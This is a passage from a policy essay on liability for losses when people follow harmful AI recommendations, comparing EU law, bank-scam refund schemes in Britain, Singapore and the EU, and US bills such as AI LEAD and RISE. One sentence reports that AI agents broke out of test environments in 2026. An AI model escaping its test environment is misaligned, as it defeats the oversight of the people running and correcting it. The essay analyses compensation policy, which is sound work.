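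Her employer's claim fails because Articles 1 and 5 give compensation only to natural persons, not companies. The directive also excludes data used for work, so a self-employed person whose client list the malware had wiped could not claim for it either. The customers are natural persons, but under recital 24 a privacy infringement, like pure economic loss, does not by itself trigger liability. They would have to claim under the GDPR, which Article 2(4) of the directive leaves intact.

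For people who work from home, the directive covers physical property more broadly than data. It excludes physical property only if they use it exclusively for professional purposes, so a laptop used for both work and family is covered. Under recital 22, it excludes any data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. If the malware ruined a laptop used for both, its owner could claim for the machine but not for a folder of photographs that also appeared on a business website. A gamer whose graphics card wore out from hidden cryptocurrency mining would have a better claim than either the trader or the employer.

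The directive therefore gives AI companies a weak reason to prevent the attacks that criminals profit from most. Under these rules, the browser company may owe nothing if a thief copies a user's passwords but could owe a few thousand euros if the thief deletes the user's holiday photographs. The same link check would stop both attacks, but the company has less reason to pay for it if it isn't liable for most of the losses.

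### Whether bad advice is a defect

Even the claim for the photographs could fail if a court treats the chatbot's answer as information. Under Recital 13, information isn't a product, and product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. American courts made a similar distinction in the mushroom-guide case.

The leading European case is *VI v Krone* (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-65/20*, 2021). An Austrian newspaper printed a herbalist's advice to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the newspaper under the 1985 directive.

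The Court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product because the advice was a service and the printed paper was only its medium. The error had nothing to do with how the newspaper itself was presented or used. The judges added that the EU had kept liability for services separate from liability for products, and that the reader might still have a claim based on fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary on the case, accepts the result but not all of the arguments for it.

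The browser company would argue that its case is the same because the chatbot gave advice about something else, the PDF program, and the browser only displayed it. The new directive added software to the definition of a product, but it still excludes services as such and now explicitly excludes information. On this view, the browser would be defective if it crashed and deleted the photographs, but not if it displayed advice that led the user to delete them.

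The woman's best reply is that the newspaper didn't write the horseradish column, whereas the software produces the chatbot's answer when it runs. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". A newspaper with a wrong number in it still works as a newspaper should, but a download assistant that picks a criminal's page has done the one thing the user asked of it badly.

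Two of the directive's examples support her. Recital 17 lists live traffic data for a navigation system among the digital services that count as components of a product. Traffic data is information, and it can do harm only if a driver or a vehicle acts on it. The smoke alarm in recital 33 also only informs people, who then have to leave the building themselves. So the directive can cover a product even when its output is information that a person must act on.

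These examples don't settle the question, because a navigation system and a smoke alarm each have a narrow function, which makes it easy to treat their information as part of how they work. A general chatbot discusses almost any subject, and if every false sentence were a defect, its maker would face strict liability for errors that a publisher could make without paying. A court could avoid this by looking at the task the chatbot was performing, much as American judges separated the flight chart from the mushroom guide. A download button, an installation command or a security setting would then count as part of how the software works.

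Like the firm that installed an invented package, the woman should therefore base her claim on the missing check rather than on the false recommendation. The check is part of the software, no human author wrote its result, and the browser would be unsafe without it whatever the screen displayed. The trader has a weaker case, because recital 13 also excludes "the mere source code of software", and OpenAI could argue that a script written in a chat window is only source code. The trader would reply that the code caused harm when it ran.

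A claim about a dedicated tool without any checks seems more likely than not to succeed on this point. For a casual answer from a general chatbot, it is safer to assume that *Krone* applies. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide the question, but national courts may not refer a suitable case to it for years.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who need to prove fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, allowed courts to request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions. It could have applied to losses that the product directive leaves out, but only where national law already allowed compensation for them.

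In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposed AI liability directive because it expected no agreement. Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected the text as premature that May, by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, and in December Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided against suing over the withdrawal.

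The argument returned in 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that its fines punish companies without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation.

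Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which aren't yet in force, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance" from national governments, and that the AI Act and the new product directive partly overlap with it. His colleague Henna Virkkunen had argued earlier that the proposal would have produced different rules in different states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The division is partly within parties. Axel Voss, a German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called in the October debate for an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

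Benifei is right that the AI Act doesn't compensate victims, so Kokalari's rulebook can't replace compensation. The product directive Síkela cites is only a partial answer because it doesn't cover stolen money or leaked data. Virkkunen's worry about different national rules is reasonable, but without the proposal, fault claims remain under 27 national laws anyway. Kokalari's concern about costs is stronger for small European firms than for the American companies whose chatbots most people use.

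Reviving the 2022 text would do little for people who follow bad advice. Recital 15 of that proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only provides information or advice and a person decides what to do. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. But a saved chat doesn't show whether the company checked the link, so the victim would still need the company's records. To help the woman in Munich, a new law would have to cover advice expressly. It would also have to make stolen money recoverable to return her €9,000, because the 2022 proposal left that question to national law.

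## Rules that divide losses from tricked bank payments

Scammers emailed a New Zealand woman that malware called FluBot had infected her Android phone, and told her to install software to protect it. Her partner searched Google for the sender's address. The AI Overview described it as "a legitimate sender address for security alerts from Google" and advised acting on its alerts. The partner, who knew that AI Overviews had a poor reputation, asked Google's press office, which confirmed that the address had nothing to do with Google. Nobody lost money, but few people could check with a press office. According to Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, if the scam had worked, Google would have owed nothing and the loss would have fallen on "the victim or the victim's bank".

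Banks are relevant here, even though they would have played no part in the bad advice, because many countries already make them refund some stolen money. A few countries also have rules for cases in which the customer was tricked into helping the thief. These cases are a lot like following a bad AI recommendation. The victim takes the harmful step, the criminal disappears, and several firms could have stepped in, such as the bank that sent the money, the bank that gave the thief an account and the phone company that delivered the fake text message.

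### Britain's equal split

In an *authorised push payment* scam, the victim is tricked into approving a transfer to the criminal. Until 2024, British refunds for these scams depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, banks that had signed the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses. The others refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator required banks to refund scam victims who paid through Faster Payments, the UK's main network for instant transfers. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, describes the terms. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half, even if neither bank did anything wrong. Victims can claim up to £85,000, and the bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. If the full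 excess is deducted, someone who loses £3,000 gets back £2,900, and each bank pays £1,450.

Customers are expected to heed relevant warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report. A bank can refuse to pay a customer who doesn't do these things only if it proves the customer was grossly negligent. It can't refuse on this ground, or deduct the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

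The rules protect individuals, charities and very small businesses, so they might cover the dental practice if a criminal used its hacked email account to send it a false invoice. They don't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

### Singapore's fixed order

Singapore's central bank and its telecoms regulator chose a different design, the Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024. Under what Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) calls a "waterfall", the bank bears the full loss if it failed in any of its listed duties. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the full loss, as Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams with victims* (2023) explained when the regulators proposed the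 scheme.

The regulators put the bank first because they see it as the gatekeeper for money leaving an account. They gave phone companies a supporting role because banks use text messages to contact customers, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing*.

The duties are specific enough to check. When someone activates a new digital token, which approves payments from a phone, the bank must block risky actions for 12 hours. It must also send immediate alerts and let customers report fraud or freeze an account at any hour. Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* notes that the regulators added a duty of fraud surveillance after a public consultation. Phone companies must block texts that carry a sender name but come from unauthorised sources, and filter out known malicious links.

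Singapore's framework covers a narrower group of victims than Britain's. IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023) limits it to unauthorised transactions caused by phishing, where typically the victim gives away login details and the thief makes the payment. If a chatbot sent a Singaporean to a fake bank login page, the bank might have to pay, provided it had also failed in a duty. Deloitte points out that the framework excludes malware scams, so it wouldn't cover the bookkeeper's PDF program. The chatbot's company would owe nothing in either case, because it isn't on the framework's list of companies that share responsibility.

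### The European Union's claim against hosts

Banks in the EU must already refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, minus up to €50, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The woman in Munich would therefore normally get her stolen €9,000 back from her bank, even though the product liability directive almost certainly gives her no claim for it.

Article 59 of the Council of the European Union's compromise text for a new Payment Services Regulation (2026) would require a bank to refund a customer whom a criminal tricked by posing as that bank through communication channels attributed to it. The customer would have to tell the bank and the police promptly, and the bank would have to prove any gross negligence by the customer. The rule would not cover impersonation of a cruise line, as in Alex Rivlin's case.

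Under Article 78(1a), the bank could then recover its refund from a company that hosted the illegal content behind the fraud, if the host knew about the content and didn't act quickly. The same right applies to refunds of unauthorised payments. Article 59a requires banks to report fraudulent content to hosts, and those reports would be good evidence of what a host knew. Recital 96d says hosts have no general duty to look for fraud. Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026) says negotiators discussed wider liability for platforms but kept only this right of recourse.

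Article 78(1a) fits a shared ChatGPT or Claude conversation containing a malicious command quite well, because a bank that refunded a victim could claim the money back from an AI company that had ignored a report of the conversation. AI Overviews are a poor fit. If a court agrees with the Munich judges that an overview is Google's own statement, Google isn't just hosting it, so the right of recourse against hosts doesn't apply. The bank would have to sue under national law instead, which could make the money harder to recover even though Google might bear more responsibility for the text.

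These rules were not yet law on 2 November, when *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported on their progress. The Council had adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to vote. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after publication, so banks are unlikely to have the new claim before autumn 2028.

### What changed once British banks had to pay

The figures for British refunds differ because they count different losses. Frontier Economics found that banks' refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all the money lost to these scams, including losses that the rules leave out. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counts only claims within the rules, and reports that banks returned 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. Refund rates still varied by firm, from 21% to 94%, though some of that gap comes from differences in record-keeping.

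The value of scams on Faster Payments also fell, by about 21%, or £73 million a year, between 2023 and the first year of the rules. The firms that stood to lose the most money improved most. Stolen money received, relative to firm size, fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms where it had been highest, compared with at most 23% at the five where it had been lowest, some of which saw no fall.

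Firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year anyway, which could explain part of this pattern but probably not most of it. Before the rules, the worst receiving firms had 25 to 40 times the fraud rate of the best, a gap too wide for bad luck to explain. Managers also described decisions they had made because of the rules. At one firm outside the old voluntary code, the chief executive led a review that produced new fraud-detection models, holds on risky payments and clearer warnings. The firm called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment". Firms that already refunded their customers mostly said the rule had sped up existing plans, with the clearest effect on checks for accounts that receive stolen money.

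From October 2023, the regulator also published data comparing banks' fraud and refund rates, but Frontier Economics found little sign that this changed what banks spent or where customers kept their money. Public rankings of how often chatbots give malicious links might have as little effect unless someone also has to pay for the losses those links cause.

Critics had predicted that customers would stop being careful. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of "reckless consumer behaviour", which is accurate but not very reassuring. Its main measure is the share of claims that banks rejected for lack of caution, about 3% by value. That share reflects how often banks felt able to prove carelessness, and banks told Frontier Economics that it was hard to reject claims on this ground even when they suspected carelessness.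 Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the policy existed, and the rest could not have taken more risks because of it. A guarantee that a chatbot's maker advertised beside every link might have more effect on how careful people are.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses on scam payments sent abroad, which the rules exclude, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they had been growing since before the rules. Frontier Economics estimates that the rules produce a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year after banks' extra costs. If the rules caused the whole increase in scam payments abroad, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the net effect is between a loss of £4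 million and a gain of £8 million.

The evaluation can't show how much of the improvement the rules caused. They applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group, and fraud might have grown without them. It covers only one year, while victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. It also can't show whether an equal split works better than Singapore's waterfall. The regulator plans a formal consultation on changes in December 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

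### An equal split for AI recommendations

In a British-style scheme, the company whose chatbot gave the bad link would refund the user, then collect half from whoever hosted the attacker's page. The host is like the receiving bank because it gave the criminal an account. If a criminal published a fake download page on the AI company's own site and its chatbot recommended it, the company would pay the full refund.

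The chatbot's company would often be unable to collect the other half of the loss from the website's host. Both British banks belong to one payment network and must follow its rules, but websites have no such network. The host may be a tiny firm abroad, or an American company with a Section 230 defence, and then the chatbot's company would bear the whole loss. That may still be better than leaving the loss with the user.

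Losses from a security breach are also harder to measure. A bank transfer has an exact amount, while a stolen password could cost its owner nothing or ruin a business. A workable scheme would cover only documented losses, such as repair bills and stolen money that no bank had refunded, up to a cap. It would also need protection against false claims, because someone could keep asking an AI for free software until a bad link appeared, and then deliberately infect an old laptop. British banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, but banks can trace where a payment went.

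### A list of duties for AI companies

A Singapore-style scheme would first need a list of duties. For links, phone numbers, commands and packages, it might look like this.

| Order of payment | Duties |
|---|---|
| 1. Integrator | Check each item against current threat lists before showing it; warn about domains and packages that are only days old; use verified addresses for banks and well-known programs; keep a record of the answer and the checks; alert users if a link later proves malicious |
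| 2. Model provider | Test new models on requests for links and packages; tell integrators about known faults, such as package names that a model repeatedly invents |
| 3. Platform | Confirm that advertisers may use a brand's name; label strangers' pages clearly; remove reported pages within a fixed time |
| 4. User or deployer | Bears the loss if everyone above met their duties |

The integrator comes first because it's the last company that can stop a link before the user sees it. The record matters almost as much as the check, because without it the user would have to prove that the company hadn't looked the link up. The scheme should therefore treat a missing record as a failed check.

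Such a list would give a careful company certainty about its duties, and a small company could buy most of the checks from a security firm. But Singapore's list excludes malware, and criminals who learn which checks an AI company must make will look for a method that passes them. The regulator would therefore have to revise the duties often.

The order has its own weakness. If the integrator skipped a check, it pays everything, and the platform pays nothing even if it ignored ten complaints about the same page. Under Britain's split, the second company would still pay a share.

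Advice about settings is also harder to list. No database could have shown Meta's engineer that a particular change would expose user data. The nearest equivalent is a duty to flag any change that gives more people access and to suggest a second approval. That would catch some dangerous advice but wouldn't show whether the advice was right.

### Paying only after a warning

An EU-style scheme would require less of AI companies. A bank, insurer or employer that had covered the victim's loss could recover it from an AI company that knew about a malicious link or false phone number and kept recommending it. The company would need a working reporting channel, a deadline for acting and a way to block the number itself, since a chatbot can repeat it in a differently worded answer.

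Because this duty would start with a complaint, it would give the company little reason to check links in advance. Banks could at least speed up the first report, because they may see fifty customers lose money through the same fake page, while each victim sees only one loss. To do so, they would have to start asking customers how they found the page.

### What AI companies can see

ECIPE's *Shared Liability*, a think tank's case against making platforms pay for payment fraud, stresses that payment firms "oversee and control" the transactions. A bank knows the amount and the recipient, can compare the payment with the customer's habits, and can hold it while someone calls to check. A chatbot's maker, by contrast, may never learn whether the user opened a link the chatbot recommended.

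This is a good objection to making AI companies responsible for everything that follows an answer, but it is much weaker against a duty to check the answer. Before it sends the answer, the company has the link, the user's question and enough time for a lookup, and what the user does later doesn't affect whether the site is on a threat list.

Some AI companies can also see more than the objection implies. A browser company can observe the download, and the maker of a coding assistant can tell when the assistant runs an approved command. The maker of a separate chat app may see a click but not what happened on the other site. A model provider that only supplies text to another company's product may see neither the click nor what followed, which is a reason to put it behind the integrator in the order of who pays.

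Banks don't see everything either. The receiving bank has usually never dealt with the victim and can't hear the criminal's phone calls. Before October 2024, British receiving banks seldom had to pay when stolen money arrived. Once they did, the worst performers found ways to receive much less of it, and they learned about another suspicious account from every claim. AI companies would likewise learn more about bad links if victims could send them claims. But they still couldn't stop the user at the last moment, as a bank can, so a British-style duty to refund every victim would be harsher on them than on banks.

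Liability for outcomes could also encourage AI companies to track people across the web and record what they install. A scheme can avoid most of that by requiring victims to supply evidence of what happened after they clicked, such as a security firm's report or a bank statement. The company would only have to keep its answer and the results of its checks.

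## Two opposed liability bills in the United States Senate

Two U.S. Senate bills would change AI developers' liability for losses from AI recommendations in opposite ways. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. In September 2025, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would class AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court.

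Neither bill has made much progress. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed Durbin's bill as introduced, with three cosponsors and no votes. PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, showed Lummis's bill in the Senate Commerce Committee in July, with no recorded activity. No further progress was known as of early December. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin and Lummis didn't run for re-election, so someone else would have to reintroduce them. Hawley could do so for AI LEAD.

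| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and in some cases anyone who uses one | Developers, including companies that sell another firm's AI under their own name, when a "learned professional" uses the product for a client |
| Standard of liability | Reasonable care in design and warnings; liability without fault for broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects | No standard of its own; immunity for errors unless the developer was reckless or acted wilfully |
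| Main defences | The risk was obvious (warning claims only); a user's unauthorised change was the sole cause (defect claims only) | The immunity itself, if the developer has published the required information and kept it up to date |
| Contract waivers | Void if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | Not mentioned |
| Who may sue | Individuals, classes of individuals, and state and federal attorneys general | Creates no new right to sue |
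| State law | Gives way only where it conflicts; states may protect people more strongly | Gives way wherever the immunity applies |

### What AI LEAD would change

Under AI LEAD, an AI system includes software that makes or facilitates "recommendations", and harm includes "financial or reputational injury". An American victim could therefore avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product and the rule against recovering purely financial losses. The trader whose wallet ChatGPT's script emptied could claim for the stolen tokens, which the EU's product directive almost certainly doesn't cover.

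The trader could sue over the original theft, because the bill applies to any suit filed after it becomes law, regardless of when the harm happened. Victims would have four years from the date they discovered the harm and its cause, so the deadline for a theft in November 2024 would be roughly November 2028. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that applying the bill to past harm raises questions of due process and fairness. The objection is a good one because new liability, though it can compensate people for old losses, can't make a company take precautions in the past.

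A victim who blames a careless design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill is unclear about whether this requirement also applies to its no-fault ground for dangerous defects, because the clause uses that ground's phrase "unreasonably dangerous" but refers by number to the ground based on carelessness. The ambiguity matters little for the coding assistant that recommended an invented package, since checking the package's age is an obvious alternative. It would matter more for a bad answer that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

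The bill also gives little guidance on dividing a loss between a model provider and an integrator, because both would usually count as developers and its rules on sharing liability apply only between developers and deployers. Those rules are also oddly worded. They make a developer and a deployer who are both at fault "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion each caused, which lawyers normally call several liability.

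The clause on waivers could help an integrator recover money from a model provider, because an integrator that operates the model for its customers is also a deployer. If the provider's contract capped its liability at one year's fees, the cap would fail if a court found it unreasonable. The clause also bars terms that rule out "any forum or procedure", which seems to include bans on class actions, and those bans matter when thousands of people lose a few hundred dollars each.

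AI LEAD doesn't mention Section 230, so a company could still try that defence if its chatbot had copied a malicious link from a criminal's page.

### What RISE would require in return for immunity

The immunity in the RISE Act covers false or misleading output, including recommendations, if a reasonable developer could have foreseen that it would cause harm. It also covers a product's failure to perform a task that the product itself states or implies it can do. To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before releasing the product. A *model card* describes the sources of training data, test results, intended uses and safeguards against errors. A *model specification* contains the instructions that shape the product's answers, including hidden ones it receives before a user types anything. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known weaknesses.

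The developer has 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new weakness. Missing the deadline removes the immunity only if the omission causes a later harm. Suppose a developer learns that its assistant often recommends a dangerous setting and doesn't tell anyone for two months. A lawyer who relies on the assistant in the sixth week could argue that a warning would have prevented the loss, but one who relies on it in the second week, still within the 30 days, would have to argue that the developer was reckless.

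### A consultant's advice under both bills

Suppose the dental practice, a company, hires a security consultant who works alone. The bookkeeper wants to reach the patient database from home, and the consultant asks an AI assistant how to arrange it. The assistant recommends opening the database to the internet behind a password. The consultant follows the advice without checking it. Within a week, a stranger guesses the password and copies the records. The practice pays for the clean-up, and criminals use the records to defraud some of the patients.

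AI LEAD covers the clean-up costs as a financial injury, but the practice probably can't sue. The section that creates the right to sue names individuals and attorneys general, not companies, and provides for damages "on behalf of individuals". The practice's lawyer could point out that the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and that its definition of a claimant includes corporations, but a court would more likely follow the section's specific list. The practice would then have only its existing state-law claims, but a dentist who owned the same practice personally, without a company, could use the federal claim.

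The patients are individuals, so they could sue the assistant's developer. They would argue that a reasonable assistant warns users before recommending that a database face the public internet, and suggests a private connection instead. A claim that the developer itself failed to warn users would be weaker, because the developer need not warn of a risk obvious to an ordinary user, who in the case of a security tool may well be a professional. The developer would also blame the consultant for following the advice and the stranger for the crime. The bill requires "proximate cause" without defining it, so the earlier arguments about foreseeable crime would all apply here too.

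The consultant counts as a deployer, a term that includes anyone who uses an AI system for their own work. The bill makes a deployer liable for substantially changing the product or intentionally misusing it, and this consultant did neither. The judge must dismiss the consultant from the federal suit on request, as long as the developer is in court and can pay. The practice can still sue the consultant for negligence or breach of contract under state law.

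The bill has no rule on comparative fault. The patients weren't careless, so there would be no reason to reduce their damages. But the bill divides a loss with a deployer only when the deployer is liable under its own narrow test, which ordinary carelessness doesn't meet. Unless a court borrowed a rule from state law, the developer could have to pay all of the patients' damages, even though a competent consultant would have spotted the mistake.

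If the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the consultant could instead be liable "to the same extent that the developer would have been", even for a defect that no amount of care could have prevented. The bill gives the consultant a right to recover from the developer, but that right is worth little against a bankrupt company. It's hard to see why a one-person business should insure the public against the failure of an AI company. The rule makes more sense for a large integrator, which can choose its supplier and demand proof of insurance.

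Under RISE, the developer's immunity depends mainly on whether the consultant is a learned professional. The consultant has specialised skills, but the definition also requires a licence, certificate or other authorisation from a federal or state authority. American states don't generally license security consultants, and the best-known qualification in the field, the CISSP, comes from a private association. A consultant whom a federal agency has approved for government work might qualify, but most who serve dental practices have no such approval. The developer would therefore get no immunity, and state law would decide the case as it does now. If the consultant did qualify, the immunity would cover every kind of loss, because the bill doesn't distinguish stolen money from lost data or physical injury.

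The answer changes if the client's adviser is a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer asks the same assistant how to share a client's confidential documents, and follows advice that leaves the folder open to anyone. Lawyers have a professional duty to protect such documents, so the developer could plausibly argue that the lawyer was providing a professional service, and it might then be immune, even though legal training doesn't cover how to secure a server. The bill would protect the developer when someone poorly equipped to check the assistant's security advice relies on it, but not when a security expert does.

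The immunity isn't limited to claims by clients. A lawyer who had compensated the client would probably have no recourse against the developer.

### Compensation, innovation and disclosure

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that RISE creates "blanket immunity" and says that licensed professionals remain responsible for their advice. This makes sense when a doctor asks an AI about a drug or a lawyer asks about a statute. Clients pay these professionals for their judgment and could still sue them if injured, and many of the professionals carry insurance against mistakes.

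A professional can correct only one answer at a time. If an assistant recommends the same dangerous setting to a thousand lawyers, the developer could fix the error once for all of them, but RISE would remove much of the developer's financial reason to do so. RISE's immunity would be easier to defend if it covered only advice within the professional's own field and only developers that had taken reasonable care.

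In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Durbin says that letting victims sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, notes that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin. The comparison is less helpful for advice than for an AI system that operates a machine because, unlike a faulty brake, a dangerous setting recommended by an AI does no harm until somebody applies it.

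Modern Action, a website that helps people contact their representatives, lists the main objections to AI LEAD: terms such as "reasonable care" and "defective" are hard to define for AI, smaller companies might struggle to comply, and strict liability could make the United States less attractive to developers. The first objection isn't decisive, because courts have long applied vague standards of care to new technologies. The last isn't decisive either, because a foreign company selling AI to Americans would face the same liability and would have to appoint an agent in the country to receive lawsuits.

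The danger to small developers is more serious. Unlike the EU directive, AI LEAD has no exception for volunteers who release free software outside any business. A student who publishes a small coding model would be a developer under the bill, with the same strict liability as OpenAI. Even a weak claim could cost the student more in legal fees than the model ever earned. Congress could add an exemption like the EU's.

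RISE also has drawbacks for small companies. An integrator that sells a chatbot under its own name must publish the sources of the training data to get immunity, but the model provider may be the only one that knows them. The provider could refuse to share them or charge for doing so.

The bill's disclosure requirement is its most useful part. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* predicts that lobbyists will push for broader rights to redact the documents, while public-interest groups may want faster updates. A security consultant could use a list of known weaknesses to decide which answers to test, but the bookkeeper probably wouldn't read one. A model card only has to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a poor test of links may be enough if every company tests its links poorly.

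Publication could also help attackers, because developers may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. If a chatbot's hidden instructions describe how it recognises malicious pages, the developer would have to publish that description or give up the immunity. Criminals could use a published description to adjust their pages to avoid detection. A narrow exception for security information, with the full text available to an independent auditor, would solve this problem.

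### California, Florida and the federal override

California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted alone, under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), the law cited in the lawsuit over OpenAI's agents. The state's labour federation supported the bill, while TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

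The rule also covers people who used the AI, so the consultant couldn't rely on that excuse either. But Civil Code section 1714.46, which contains the rule, expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The assistant's developer and the consultant could therefore still blame each other for giving the advice or following it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the law "narrow but targeted", and it doesn't settle most of the dispute over a followed recommendation.

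On September 8, 2026, Florida attorney general James Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the penalties could include fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring, but that his office hadn't released the full text. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* adds that a court could suspend a company's business in the state and that the proposal would also address scammers' use of AI. It also reports that Uthmeier plans to seek legislation in the session beginning in March.

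Restitution could help someone who can't afford a lawsuit, because the state would bring the case. But CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* describes the target as AI that helps commit or "abet" crimes, and aiding a crime normally requires intent. A company whose chatbot repeats a fake download link has usually been careless at worst. Unless the bill relaxes the intent requirement, prosecutors would have a better case against a company that knew criminals were using its product and did nothing.

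Congress could override some state laws before Florida acts. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI, so it would probably survive. California's rule is less certain to survive because it singles out AI, although it concerns arguments in court more than model development. The draft's replacement for state law wouldn't compensate a hacked user. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes safety plans for catastrophic risks, audits and civil penalties for large developers.

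Senators have drafted broader proposals. In March, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that would create a federal product liability claim for AI and end Section 230. According to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), the draft would leave generally applicable state law in place, including judge-made law such as negligence. A later draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If victims couldn't sue for breach of that duty, they could lose state protections without gaining a replacement.

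None of these drafts appears to have become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

The newest liability proposals concern AI agents. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make agents' developers and operators liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. If Congress made companies liable for what agents do but not for what people do on an AI's advice, a company could reduce its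 exposure by adding an "approve" button and arguing that the user made the decision.

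## One compromise under five liability rules, with numbers

A liability rule decides who pays for a loss and also affects how much companies and users spend on preventing one. Economists concentrate on the second effect and usually look for the rule with the lowest total cost, meaning the money and time people spend on precautions plus the losses that still happen.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) illustrates this with an accident that would cost 100. Without care, it has a 15% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care has the lowest total, although high care would prevent more accidents. People who never pay for the accidents they cause have no financial reason to take care. If they must pay for all of them, they choose moderate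 care, because their own costs then equal society's.

### The party that can prevent the loss most cheaply

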